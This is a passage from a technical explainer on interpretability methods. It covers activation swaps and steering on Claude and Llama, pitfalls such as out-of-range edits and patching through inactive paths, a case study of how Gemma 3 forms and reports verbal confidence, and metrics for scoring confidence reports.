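To test that, they made concept vectors without the lens. They asked the model to "Tell me about" a concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part and the rest, and repeated the swaps with each part.

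| What they swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Target in the top five outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | – | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

The team rescaled every edit to the same size. This makes the directions comparable, but it stretched the J-space part almost four times as much as the remainder (√(93/6.5) ≈ 3.8). The percentages therefore show how effective each direction is at equal length, not how much each contributes in an ordinary run.

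The 5% might have come about indirectly, if later layers detected the concept in the remainder and wrote it back into the J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap of the remainder while clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates at every layer and position to their values in the unedited run. The effect fell to zero, so the remainder had affected the report only through the J-space.

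They got a similar but less extreme result for concepts that the model uses without naming. A prompt about a country's capital might describe China without mentioning it. They built a probe for each unstated concept from prompts with different clues and questions, so that the probe would not contain the answer. Across 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part of the probe produced the answer for the new concept 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. Clamping reduced the 28% to 6%. The remainder matters more here than for naming a sport, but most of its effect again depends on the J-space.

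### Injecting a word before the reply

In the sport experiment, the edit covers the position where the model names its choice, so it could directly affect the next word. This is less of a concern when the injection is earlier in the prompt. *J-Space* quotes the prompt used for that injection, the one about an implanted thought, in which a researcher announces injections on half the trials.

Gurnee and colleagues added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the activations at every token of the user's question. The model then named lightning at the point in its reply where it identified the thought, and nowhere else in the reply. Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected one in the majority of trials. The J-space part of a concept vector worked almost as often as the pure J-lens vector, but the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength, and almost none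 under the clamp. These rates don't measure whether models can tell an injection from no injection.

Pranav Viswanath ran a related test on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. He fitted a J-lens at layer 53 and made concept vectors for words such as "elephants", "secrecy" and "justice". He split each vector into the part inside the subspace spanned by the top r directions of the Jacobian and the part outside it, then injected the two parts separately at equal length. The Claude team split vectors differently, using the J-space, which allows only sums of a few J-lens vectors.

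The result depended heavily on r. At r = 200, with 16 concepts, the model named the outside part about half the time and never named the inside part, which is the reverse of the Claude result. At r = 2,000, it named the inside part 80% of the time and never named the outside part. Viswanath attributes the reversal to the outside part still holding about 94% of the variance at r = 200, including much that the model could report.

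However, he chose 2,000 after trying a range of values, and the naming rate fell again above it. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so 2,000 directions would capture about 24% of a random vector, and they captured only about 30% of the concept vectors. The test is decent evidence that some parts of a concept vector affect what the model reports while others don't, but weak evidence that the boundary lies where Gurnee and colleagues put it.

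Two of his follow-up tests are still informative. In the first, he combined the inside part of one concept with the outside part of another, for example "justice" inside and "loneliness" outside. The model named a concept in only three of 12 trials, but it named the inside one each time. In the second, he injected outside parts while the model read neutral text. This raised the log-probability of the concept's word by an average of 13.7 to 21.1 nats (units of the natural logarithm), a very large increase, yet the model named none of these concepts when asked about an injected thought. Making a word more likely is evidently a different effect from making a concept available for the model to report.

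In a further replication, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated some of the Claude findings on an open-weight model for the commentaries that Anthropic published from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

### One edit, several questions

Besides changing the named language, the greeting and the currency, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the activations changed the model's example of an author in the Spanish passage's language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. In another task, Gurnee and colleagues inserted a French sentence into the passage and asked whether the language changed partway through. The model still answered yes after the swap. Across eight passages, answers that depended on identifying the language changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the swap hardly affected how the model continued the passage or whether it detected the odd sentence.

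"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four kinds of task, though only some of them used it.

This experiment has a gap because the team applied the swap only to the tokens of the question, so a model continuing the passage could still take the language from the unedited passage. A second experiment edited every position. The model saw text broken into lines of equal width and had to continue it, state the width, or give the first letter of the width as a word. Replacing every count in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties changed the stated width from 46 to 65 and the letter from F to S, but the model kept breaking lines at the old width. However, no numbers appeared in the lens when the model was only continuing the text, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange. The second experiment therefore supports the same conclusion mainly through the absence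 of numbers in the lens.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the unaffected tasks as automatic, but they can't yet predict which tasks will be automatic. They picked these tasks because the distinction seemed clear. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* credits the workspace idea with useful predictions but warns that it is easy to read too much into after-the-fact analysis.

They also tested reuse on a larger scale, with swaps such as France for China in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent. Four kinds of concept with four questions each gave 192 trials. The new concept's answer ranked first in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials, and number-word swaps worked in none of 48 at normal strength.

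Failures occurred mainly where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of "seven" may not align with the J-lens vector for that word. A researcher testing "sure" and "unsure" should therefore measure how strongly the candidate variable is present before editing it.

### Edits that only push a word

A direction can raise the score of "yes" without representing anything the model would describe as certainty. This concern applies especially to J-lens vectors, because they are defined by their average effect on the model's output. Several results for Claude are evidence against it, and each suggests a check for other experiments.

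On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" in the activations changes the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such prompts, swapping the unstated concept produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But the vector for "ant" might contain a little of "6", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, "8" for "6", and compared where in the network each swap worked. If the concept swap had worked by inserting the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth, but the concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

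The team also inserted the same value at different steps of a calculation that doubles 21 to get 42, then adds 7 to get 49. When they replaced 42 with 63, the probability of "70" rose sharply, since 63 + 7 = 70. When they replaced 21 with 63 instead, the probability of "133" rose, since 63 × 2 + 7 = 133. If the edit had only made the word "63" more likely, it would have had the same effect both times.

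They also found that the same vector can have different effects at different depths. They gave Claude a sentence that implied a country without naming it, by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" in late layers, from 75% to 92% of the depth, made the model less likely to say "France" in reply to either question. Removing it earlier, from 38% to 54%, barely affected the model's answers when it was asked for the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. An equally large edit to another country's vector had a much smaller effect. In late layers the vector behaves like a push towards saying "France", while in earlier layers the model uses it to work out what not to say.

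A simpler check for a yes-or-no report is to reverse the question. An edit that lowers the model's certainty should turn "yes" into "no" when the user asks "Are you sure?" and "no" into "yes" when the user asks "Do you have doubts?" An edit that only makes the word "no" more likely will produce "no" for both questions.

### Activations outside the normal range

The steering strength α has no natural upper limit. A large enough α produces an activation that no ordinary prompt would, and later layers may then respond in ways that don't show how they normally work. A swap can cause the same problem if the experimenter strengthens it. In the worked example, doubling the change gives h′ = (2, 4, 5), and the coordinates go from 3 and 1 to −1 and 5. The activation is longer than before, and the source concept's coordinate is negative, which the definition of the J-space doesn't allow.

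The basic precaution is to record v·h in ordinary runs that end in each answer class and keep the edited value within that range. The length of the edited activation should also stay within its ordinary range. Results at several edit strengths are more useful than results at only the best one, because an effect that appears only at the highest strengths is suspect.

Another precaution is to compare the edit with unrelated edits of the same size. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they asked Claude models to describe their stream of consciousness. At each position, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions in the layers between 38% and 54% of the model's depth. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 then used much less language about experience, as scored by another model. Control edits of the same size left the amount near its usual level, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the result.

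The same ablation also removed such language when the models described another person's experience, for example someone waiting by the phone for bad news. The size control had succeeded, but this test showed that the edit was not specific to the models' reports about themselves. An experiment on confidence also needs a comparison task, perhaps one in which the model judges how sure a character in a story is.

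### A general shift towards "yes"

Many experiments on model reports ask one yes-or-no question and count an increase in "yes" replies as success. An edit to the activations could pass this test by making the model more agreeable, or by disrupting the model if it defaults to "yes" when its activations make little sense.

Viswanath had this problem with Llama. He first measured the probability that the model would say "yes" when asked whether it detected a thought. With six concepts, injecting the part of a concept inside his subspace gave a probability of 0.025, and injecting the part outside it gave 0.002, as he had hoped. With 16 concepts, the outside part gave the higher probability. He then injected random directions from inside the subspace. These gave probabilities between 0.077 and 0.095, compared with 0.038 for the inside parts of real concepts, but the model never named a concept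 in those trials. He dropped the measure and counted only correct names.

Asking for a name works because agreeableness can't supply the right word. Where the report has to be "yes" or "no", the experimenter can apply the same edit to control questions whose correct answer is plainly "no", such as whether Paris is in Spain, and subtract:

specific effect = (change in M on the report question) − (change in M on the control questions).

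If the edit raises M by 2.0 on the report question and by 1.8 on the controls, only 0.2 of the increase counts as an effect on the report. Random directions of the same length, drawn from the same subspace as the candidate, give a second baseline for this calculation.

### Patching through an inactive path

The hardest problem to spot is that copying an activation's value along a single direction from one run into another can change the output through a path that the network doesn't use in either run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, showed this.

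A made-up site with two numbers, h = (a, b), shows how. The value of a is 1 before "sure" and −1 before "unsure", but no later layer reads it, so it is disconnected. Later layers would add b to M, but b is 0 in every ordinary run, so it is dormant. The experimenter has found the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 and copies the component along v from an "unsure" run into a "sure" run:

- The difference between the runs is (−1, 0) − (1, 0) = (−2, 0).
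- Its component along v is (−1, −1).
- The patched activation is (1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1).

The site now lowers M by 1, and the report moves towards "unsure". But copying the whole site would have given (−1, 0), which leaves b at 0 and M unchanged. The patch used the difference in a to activate b. The site contributes nothing in ordinary runs, yet this result can look like proof that it controls the report.

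Makelov, Lange and Nanda found a real case in the indirect object task, where a model has to complete a sentence with the right name. They patched a single direction in the hidden activations of one MLP layer, the small neural network within a layer of the transformer. This lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole MLP layer raised it slightly, by 8%. They then split the direction into a part that the layer's output weights remove and a part that those weights pass on. The removed part distinguished the two kinds of sentence much better, but the other part produced the effect.

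Their comparisons give two checks. The first patches the whole site to see whether the effect survives. The second removes the ignored part of the direction and patches along what remains. In the example, what remains is (0, 1), and the patch has no effect because the two runs don't differ along that direction.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) contested the conclusion, arguing, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. *Whose Effect Is It?* also notes that patching the direction that Makelov, Lange and Nanda accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole site. Such a result is therefore a reason for further tests, but it is not conclusive by itself. Other parts of the site may, for example, counteract the direction in ordinary runs.

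The more recent work also shows why keeping activations in their normal range does not prevent this problem. The component of a difference along one direction is never longer than the whole difference. In the example, the edit has length 1.4 and the natural difference has length 2, so the edit would pass a check on size. The risk is greatest when researchers train a direction to have the largest possible effect on the output, because training can find a path that the network otherwise never uses.

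This is less likely to affect the swaps on Claude, but it still could. Nobody trained J-lens vectors to make these particular swaps succeed, and the swaps worked best where the original concept was strongly present beforehand. But a swap sets the target's coordinate to a new value, and the vector for "Rugby" might be inactive in that context. Recording its coordinate in runs where the model picks rugby unprompted would show whether the edited value ever occurs naturally.

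### Why a successful edit says nothing about truth

None of these tests checks whether the model's reply is correct. When the Spanish-to-French swap worked, the model wrongly said that a Spanish passage was in French. Gurnee and colleagues rightly counted this as a success because they were testing whether the edit would control the answer.

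## A worked case: how Gemma 3 stores and reports its confidence

The swaps on Claude changed low-stakes reports, such as the name of a sport. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) applied similar edits to a report that people do rely on, the confidence a model states in its own answer. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They tried five kinds of intervention on the confidence report and compared the effects at several positions in the prompt.

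### Two hypotheses about timing

The main question was when the model works out its confidence. The just-in-time hypothesis is that it does so only when prompted for a rating, using the question and answer at the last token before the report. The cached-retrieval hypothesis is that it forms an estimate as soon as the answer is complete, stores it in the activations next to the answer, and retrieves it when prompted for a rating.

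The order of the prompt separates the two. The prompt begins with a statement that the model will see a question and an answer it gave earlier. The question and answer come next, followed by a line break. The instructions to rate how likely the answer is to be correct, without giving reasons, appear only after that line break. The prompt ends with "Confidence:", so the next token begins the report.

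Attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the newline after the answer cannot depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. If that activation controls the rating the model reports, the model formed the activation before any request for a rating.

This argument has a gap, because the prompt's opening sentence mentions an earlier answer, which may suggest that a check is coming. Kumaran and colleagues point out that supplying an answer as text gives the same activations as generating it. But that holds only if the preceding text is the same, and here it differed, because the rating instructions came at the start of the run that produced the answers. The experiments therefore show what Gemma does when it reads its answer in this prompt, but they are weaker evidence that it rates every answer it writes.

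### Ten classes and four positions

The model reports its confidence by choosing one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Kumaran and colleagues adapted an older prompt so that each class starts with a different token, such as "Really", "Unlikely", "Better" or "Highly". The first token identifies the class, so a single pass through the network is enough to measure the reported confidence.

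They used three measures. One is the change in stated confidence, with each class counted as the midpoint of its range, so that "Highly likely" is 0.85. Another is the share of trials in which the first token of the report changes. The last is a logit difference, where z is a token's score and y is the class from the unedited run:

logit difference = z_y − (average z of the other nine classes).

The two positions of interest were the newline after the answer and the final colon. The controls were the token right after the newline and an earlier colon in the instructions. An effect at the newline but not one token later would be hard to attribute to general disruption.

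Without any edits, Gemma answered 77.4% of 7,858 questions correctly. Its confidence reports had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. It used the higher confidence classes more often, but the low ones appeared often enough to allow a comparison between the two ends.

### Steering moves the report from both positions

To make a steering vector, the team took the 25 trials with the highest confidence and the 25 with the lowest, and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the vector does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled the vector to 3% of the activation's length, then multiplied it by 2 or 5, bringing it to 6% or 15% of that length. They also used another model to check that the answers contained no hedges such as "maybe" or "perhaps", which the vector might otherwise have picked up.

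They then steered the model on 200 other questions, half from the top three classes and half from the bottom three. Its average confidence on these questions was 0.55 before steering. At the newline, steering along the vector raised stated confidence and steering against it lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the two control positions had no effect.

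Both hypotheses predict that steering at the final colon has an effect, but only cached retrieval predicts that steering at the newline also has one, and that it appears at an earlier layer than the effect at the colon.

Steering the last token of the answer also worked, but steering its first token did not. Kumaran and colleagues left the last answer token out of their later analyses of where confidence is stored because editing it could change what the answer means. That choice is reasonable, but it excludes a position that may also hold the confidence estimate.

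### Restoring or removing the newline has a partial effect

The patching experiment started from 200 high-confidence trials. The team replaced the input vectors of the answer tokens with averages from other trials, which hid the answer from the model. Its confidence dropped to the lowest class, and the first token of the report changed every time. The team then restored the original activation at one position and one layer.

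Restoring the final colon in late layers brought back almost all of the reported confidence, as it must because the colon is the last position. Restoring the newline is more informative. At layer 25, it recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token next to it recovered effectively none (−1.4%). If reported confidence had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to about 0.27.

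We would expect a partial recovery if the newline carries the estimate, because the rest of the network was still processing a hidden answer. We would expect it equally if the newline is one of several places where the model keeps the estimate.

In the ablation experiment, the team replaced the activation at one position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. They ran 400 test trials per layer and position. Replacing the activation at the newline disrupted the reports somewhat, most of all at layer 25, and replacing it at the final colon did so from about layer 30. Replacing it at the control token had no effect.

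Kumaran and colleagues argue that the average of high- and low-confidence activations does not represent medium confidence, just as an average of "brilliant" and "terrible" would not mean "mediocre". This is hard to reconcile with their steering experiment, which treats confidence as a direction. If confidence does lie along a direction, the average falls in the middle of it, and some of the disruption could be a shift towards the middle confidence classes. The two measures they used here, the changed tokens and the logit difference, can't distinguish such a shift from damage.

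### Swapping the newline transfers the confidence level

The activation at the newline might contain only a description of the answer, from which the model later computes its confidence. To test this, the team copied the whole newline activation from one trial (the donor) into another (the recipient), leaving the recipient's question and answer unchanged.

| Recipient | Donor | Expected if the newline holds a confidence level | Expected if it holds only content |
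|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Report falls | Disruption unrelated to the donor's confidence |
| Low | High | Report rises | Disruption unrelated to the donor's confidence |
| High | High | Little change | The same disruption |
| Low | Low | Little change | The same disruption |

The 400 high-confidence recipients and 400 low-confidence recipients each received both kinds of donor. Only 221 different low-confidence trials were available, so the team reused some, and the low-confidence half of the experiment has less independent data than its size suggests. The team also matched donors to recipients on question and answer length.

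The reported confidence moved towards the donor's, whether that was higher or lower, and it moved more than in the same-confidence swaps. The effect peaked at layer 26 and appeared on all three measures. Swaps at the final colon produced the same pattern in later layers, but swaps at the control token did not.

This is the best evidence in the study. The team copied the whole activation from an ordinary run, which avoids the problem that Makelov, Lange and Nanda found with patching a single direction. The same-confidence swaps control for the effect of inserting foreign content. The swaps also can't change the task answer, because it is already in the prompt.

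The swaps do not show what the transferred state represents. High-confidence and low-confidence trials also differ in ways other than confidence. For instance, the high-confidence questions may be about better-known people, or their answers may fit the question more obviously. Swapping any state that differs between the two groups and affects the rating would produce the same result.

A later experiment at least makes it unlikely that the newline stores a particular word. The team repeated the interventions with a prompt that asks for a number from 0 to 100 but has the same text as the original prompt up to the end of the answer. Edits at the newline also affected the numbers, and just pushing the model towards the token "Almost" would not raise a number.

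### Following the information with attention blocking

If the newline stores the estimate, the estimate can reach later tokens only through attention. Attention blocking sets one token's attention weight on another to zero, which removes only that connection.

The full prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the final colon, and any of them could relay the information. Kumaran and colleagues therefore wrote a short prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked connections between tokens in windows of 12 layers on 500 trials. Blocking the final colon's connections to the question and the answer changed about 10% of the reports, no more than blocking its connection to the control token. Blocking its connection to the newline changed about 21%, with the peak at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline's connection to the answer changed about 20%, with the peak at layers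 22 to 28. This order is consistent with information passing from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

With the full prompt, cutting the colon off from the newline had no effect. The team then blocked larger sets of connections.

| Connections blocked in the full prompt | First tokens changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and the answer | about 10% |
| All later tokens reading the newline | 20% |
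| All later tokens reading the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, but the newline may still read it | 20% |
| All later tokens reading any answer token | 70% |
| The same, but the newline may still read them | 40% |

When no token can read the end of the answer, only half of the reports still begin with the same token. If the newline alone can read it, 80% do, so the newline clearly passes on information about the answer. But 80% also begin with the same token when no later token can read the newline. The model apparently has at least two routes for this information, each of which can partly replace the other.

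Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the blocking rules out just-in-time computation and that cached retrieval is the dominant route, though perhaps not the only one. Both conclusions go somewhat too far. The blocking rules out only the version of just-in-time computation in which the final colon attends directly to the question and answer. In the full prompt, the instruction tokens can also attend to the answer, when the request for a rating is already in context. Any estimate computed at those tokens would be a response to the request, and blocking the colon's attention would not reveal it. The percentages also don't show which route dominates.

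Work on smaller models suggests that computation at the report position may also contribute to the confidence score. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on questions the models had answered wrongly. They replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one and traced which components changed the confidence score. They used only the cases where the right answer lowered confidence, a narrow selection. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, pushed the score up at the last token of the prompt. Removing under 0.6% of the network's connections eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference for high scores over low ones.

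These components responded to the answer in the prompt largely regardless of whether it was correct. Some of them could be retrieving a stored estimate, but the model could also be adding a fixed bias toward claiming high confidence just before it replies. Gemma 3 27B may or may not behave the same way.

### Whether the edited activations were normal

Kumaran and colleagues checked their edits against the natural variation in 3,000 ordinary trials. They compared the length of the activations and their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. They report that every intervention stayed within the natural range, but their figures show an exception.

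At the newline in layer 25, the middle 90% of comparisons between ordinary trials had cosine similarities from 0.998 to 1.000. The weaker steering gave 0.999, and the stronger steering gave 0.992 and 0.994, both below that range. A similarity of 0.992 is an angle of about 7 degrees, compared with less than 4 degrees for 0.998. The vector's length stayed within or at the edge of its normal range.

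This doesn't undermine the result, because steering also worked at lower strengths, and the stronger steering took the control token out of its range too without changing the reports. But cosine similarity is an insensitive measure here. If activations from unrelated questions are almost parallel, nearly all of each vector is common to every trial, and the part that distinguishes "sure" from "unsure" hardly affects the score. An edit could make that part abnormal and still get a normal score.

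The figures cover steering, patching and ablation. The check matters least for the swaps, because they insert an activation the model itself produced, though in a different context.

### Is the report a readout of token probabilities?

Gemma's stated confidence could just be the answer's token probabilities put into words. Decision neuroscientists would call this a first-order account, in which the signal that drives a choice also sets the confidence in it. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the choice and so can detect that it was a mistake.

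Kumaran and colleagues tested this with probes. They fitted regressions that predict stated confidence and measured R², the share of its variance that the regression explains on held-out trials. Six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the value for the first token, together gave an R² of 0.10. They then added the newline activation and calculated

R²_unique = R²(activation and log-probabilities) − R²(log-probabilities alone).

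This peaked at 0.38 around layer 40. The newline therefore contains a good deal of information about the coming report that these summaries lack. For comparison, confidence ratings from two runs on the same questions correlated at 0.63, so the ratings from one run explain about 40% of the variance in the other.

Decoding alone would have been a poor guide to where steering works, because the probes could also decode stated confidence at the control token and the earlier colon, where steering had no effect.

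The team also tested the colon just before the answer, where the model computes its probabilities for the first answer token. Steering, patching and ablation at this position did not change the model's confidence reports. A probe there explained about 20% of the variance in confidence, compared with about 75% at the newline. (The 75% isn't comparable with the 38% above, because this comparison used a tuned regression penalty and the earlier analysis used a fixed one.) Kumaran and colleagues take the result as support for a second-order account.

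That inference is weaker than it looks. When the model rates an answer, the answer is in the prompt, and the newline position can attend to it. The model could therefore estimate again how probable the answer is, without using anything from the position before it. The null result shows that the report does not depend on that one position, but the report could still depend on the same evidence.

The log-probabilities of a free-text answer are also an imperfect stand-in for that evidence, because a model that is sure of a fact may divide its probability between several ways of phrasing it. When the wording is fixed, the scores look more like real confidence. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had four models that accept images choose between two answers, such as which of two patches has the higher contrast. Among images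 of equal difficulty, the models were more likely to be right when the gap between the two answers' scores was larger. As the images got easier, the gap grew for right answers and shrank for wrong ones, as an ideal observer's evidence would. Token scores can therefore carry an estimate of correctness themselves, so the contrast between mere fluency and a richer evaluation is too simple.

### Repeats on other models and datasets

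The team repeated the experiments with other prompts, questions and models. The newline mattered in all of them, but not every experiment succeeded everywhere.

| Repeat | Result at the newline | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, numbers from 0 to 100 | Steering, patching, ablation and swaps worked | ECE 0.16 and AUROC 0.73, close to the version with words |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | The same interventions worked | Steering had less effect than in Gemma |
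| Gemma 3 27B on BigMath | Patching, ablation and swaps worked | Gemma solved only 40.2% of the problems |
| Gemma 3 27B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Patching and ablation worked | Swaps gave only a non-significant trend, from low to high |
| Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model | Patching and swaps worked | Ablation had no effect |

Qwen rarely used the extreme classes, so its high-confidence trials came from "Likely" and its low-confidence trials from "Unlikely". The swaps on Qwen therefore tested a smaller difference in confidence. Reported confidence was mostly high on MMLU and in Magistral, which chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time.

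Magistral writes out its reasoning before it answers. Probes found more and more information about the coming confidence report along the reasoning text, and by the last token of the reasoning there was about as much as at the newline. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that when the newline is missing, the model can retrieve the estimate from there at the final colon, which would explain why patching worked and ablation didn't. If so, the newline in this model is sufficient to influence the report but not necessary for it.

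These results also may not carry over to small models, whose reports can be so uninformative that it would matter little if a newline controlled them. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which works with Gemma 3 4B, describes cases where stated confidence is near chance while probes on the same questions reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8.

### Does Gemma evaluate its answers?

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that verbal confidence reflects "sophisticated self-evaluation". The interventions justify part of that conclusion. They show that Gemma forms a state after the answer and before the rating instructions, and that this state transfers from one question to another and changes the reported confidence. This meets the main requirements of a representation test for this class of answers.

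The word "evaluation" further implies that the model assesses whether the answer fits the question. Hiding the answer lowered confidence to the minimum, so the reported confidence depends on more than the question. But hiding the answer left an averaged, meaningless one in its place, which is easy to reject. The state could still reflect something fairly crude, such as how familiar the people and places in the question and answer are. A better test would keep the question the same and compare the right answer with an equally familiar wrong one.

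The description "sophisticated" rests on the regressions, which show that the newline contains information beyond a few summaries of token probability, but not that this extra information helps judge the answer. An answer's average log-probability distinguished right from wrong slightly better than Gemma's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). Kumaran later found, in four models including Gemma 3 27B, that the part of verbal confidence not shared with log-probabilities was almost unrelated to correctness, though it did predict whether the model would stand by its answer.

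The interventions also don't explain Gemma's calibration. Its ECE and AUROC come from runs without edits, and none of the three measures of an edit's effect accounts for whether the task answer was right. One could test whether the state at the newline makes the reports informative by ablating it on a large set of questions and recalculating the AUROC. If the reports changed but the AUROC stayed at 0.71, the information about correctness would be reaching them by another route.

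## Scoring reports against what actually happened

The AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma's confidence reports came from a tracking test. In this kind of test, the experimenter determines which task answers are right, uses questions the model sometimes gets wrong, and collects reports in more than one wording. The experimenter then measures discrimination with AUROC and, separately, calibration with ECE.

### Settling the outcome first

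The grading rule has to be final before anyone looks at the reports. Otherwise an experimenter can, even unintentionally, choose the rule that makes the reports look best. A grader who has read a report of "almost certain" may also grade a borderline answer more leniently.

Automatic graders need checking too. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested four open models on factual questions and measured confidence by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The grading script accepted only exact or near matches to a list of correct answers, so it rejected many correct answers that came inside a longer sentence. A comparison with 1,200 human judgements showed that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Correcting the grades raised Mistral's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and moved its confidence signal from the most informative of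 the four to third. Earlier versions of the paper had reported that confidence revealed less about correctness in more accurate models. With the corrected grades, this pattern weakened on one dataset and disappeared on the other.

Such an error does the most harm when answer length correlates with confidence. If a model writes longer answers when it is unsure, the script will mark more of those answers as wrong, and the model's confidence will appear to track correctness. A hand-checked sample should therefore cover every model and every level of confidence.

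### Choosing the questions

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it is undefined for a model that gets everything right and imprecise for one that rarely makes mistakes. At 95% accuracy, 1,000 questions yield only 50 wrong answers. A pilot run on other questions from the same source shows whether the difficulty is suitable.

A question set that mixes capital cities with research mathematics will give almost any model a high AUROC, because the wording alone shows which questions are harder. Questions that look about equally difficult make a stricter test.

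### Asking in more than one way

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, collected confidence reports from five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, in three formats. In the first, the model gave a number from 0 to 100. In the second, it chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, it could answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If all three formats measured the same underlying confidence, they would rank the questions in a similar order. The researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance, but found 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passes, and −0.07 between numbers and passes.

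The scoring rule shows how inconsistent the reports were. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, so passing makes sense only when p is below two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher. Nearly nine in ten of the numerical reports were that high, which left little variation to correlate with other measures. Larger models may be more consistent, but a result from a single wording could be due to that wording on any model.

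The design of a scale and the labels on it can both affect what a model reports. Cacioli cites a finding by Dai (2026) that more than 78% of reports on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three round numbers, and *Rescaling confidence* (2026) varies the design of the scale to see how that changes the measurement. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 54 open-weight models classify strings of letters and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven of the models made the same bet every time, including Gemma 3 27B, which always bet low although it classified 86.7% of the strings correctly. In a rerun, Hou and colleagues labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels. Of 51 models, 30 chose the same letter on at least 90% of the bets, whichever amount it stood for, and without the swap this preference could have been mistaken for caution.

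The experimenter also has to decide whether the model sees its answer when it makes the report. In the Gemma experiments the model saw its answer, so it was judging a particular answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) puts the question and the request for a report in separate conversations, so the model has to predict whether it knows the answer. A model could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

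### Why calibration and discrimination need separate scores

If a model gets 60% of its answers right and reports 60% confidence every time, its ECE is 0 but its AUROC is only 0.50. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the opposite case, a model that reports 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. A user could separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but would be badly misled by taking the 99% at face value.

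The Brier score combines the two properties. With pᵢ as the stated probability for answer i, and yᵢ as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

Brier score = average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better. A model whose true chance of being right is q gets the best expected score by reporting q, so it can't improve its score by exaggerating. For answers grouped by stated probability, the score also splits into three parts:

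Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its share of right answers, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, which gives 0.24 when 60% of the answers are right.

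| Reports, with 60% of answers right | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 100% if right, 99% if wrong | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Model B from the 100-question example (90% and 30%) | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The constant report gets a better Brier score than the one that separates the answers perfectly, so the Brier score can't replace the separate measures. Its parts show that rescaling would fix the second model's reports but wouldn't help the first model's. The bands also have to be narrow enough, because ten-point bands put 99% and 100% together, which reduces the resolution in the second row to zero.

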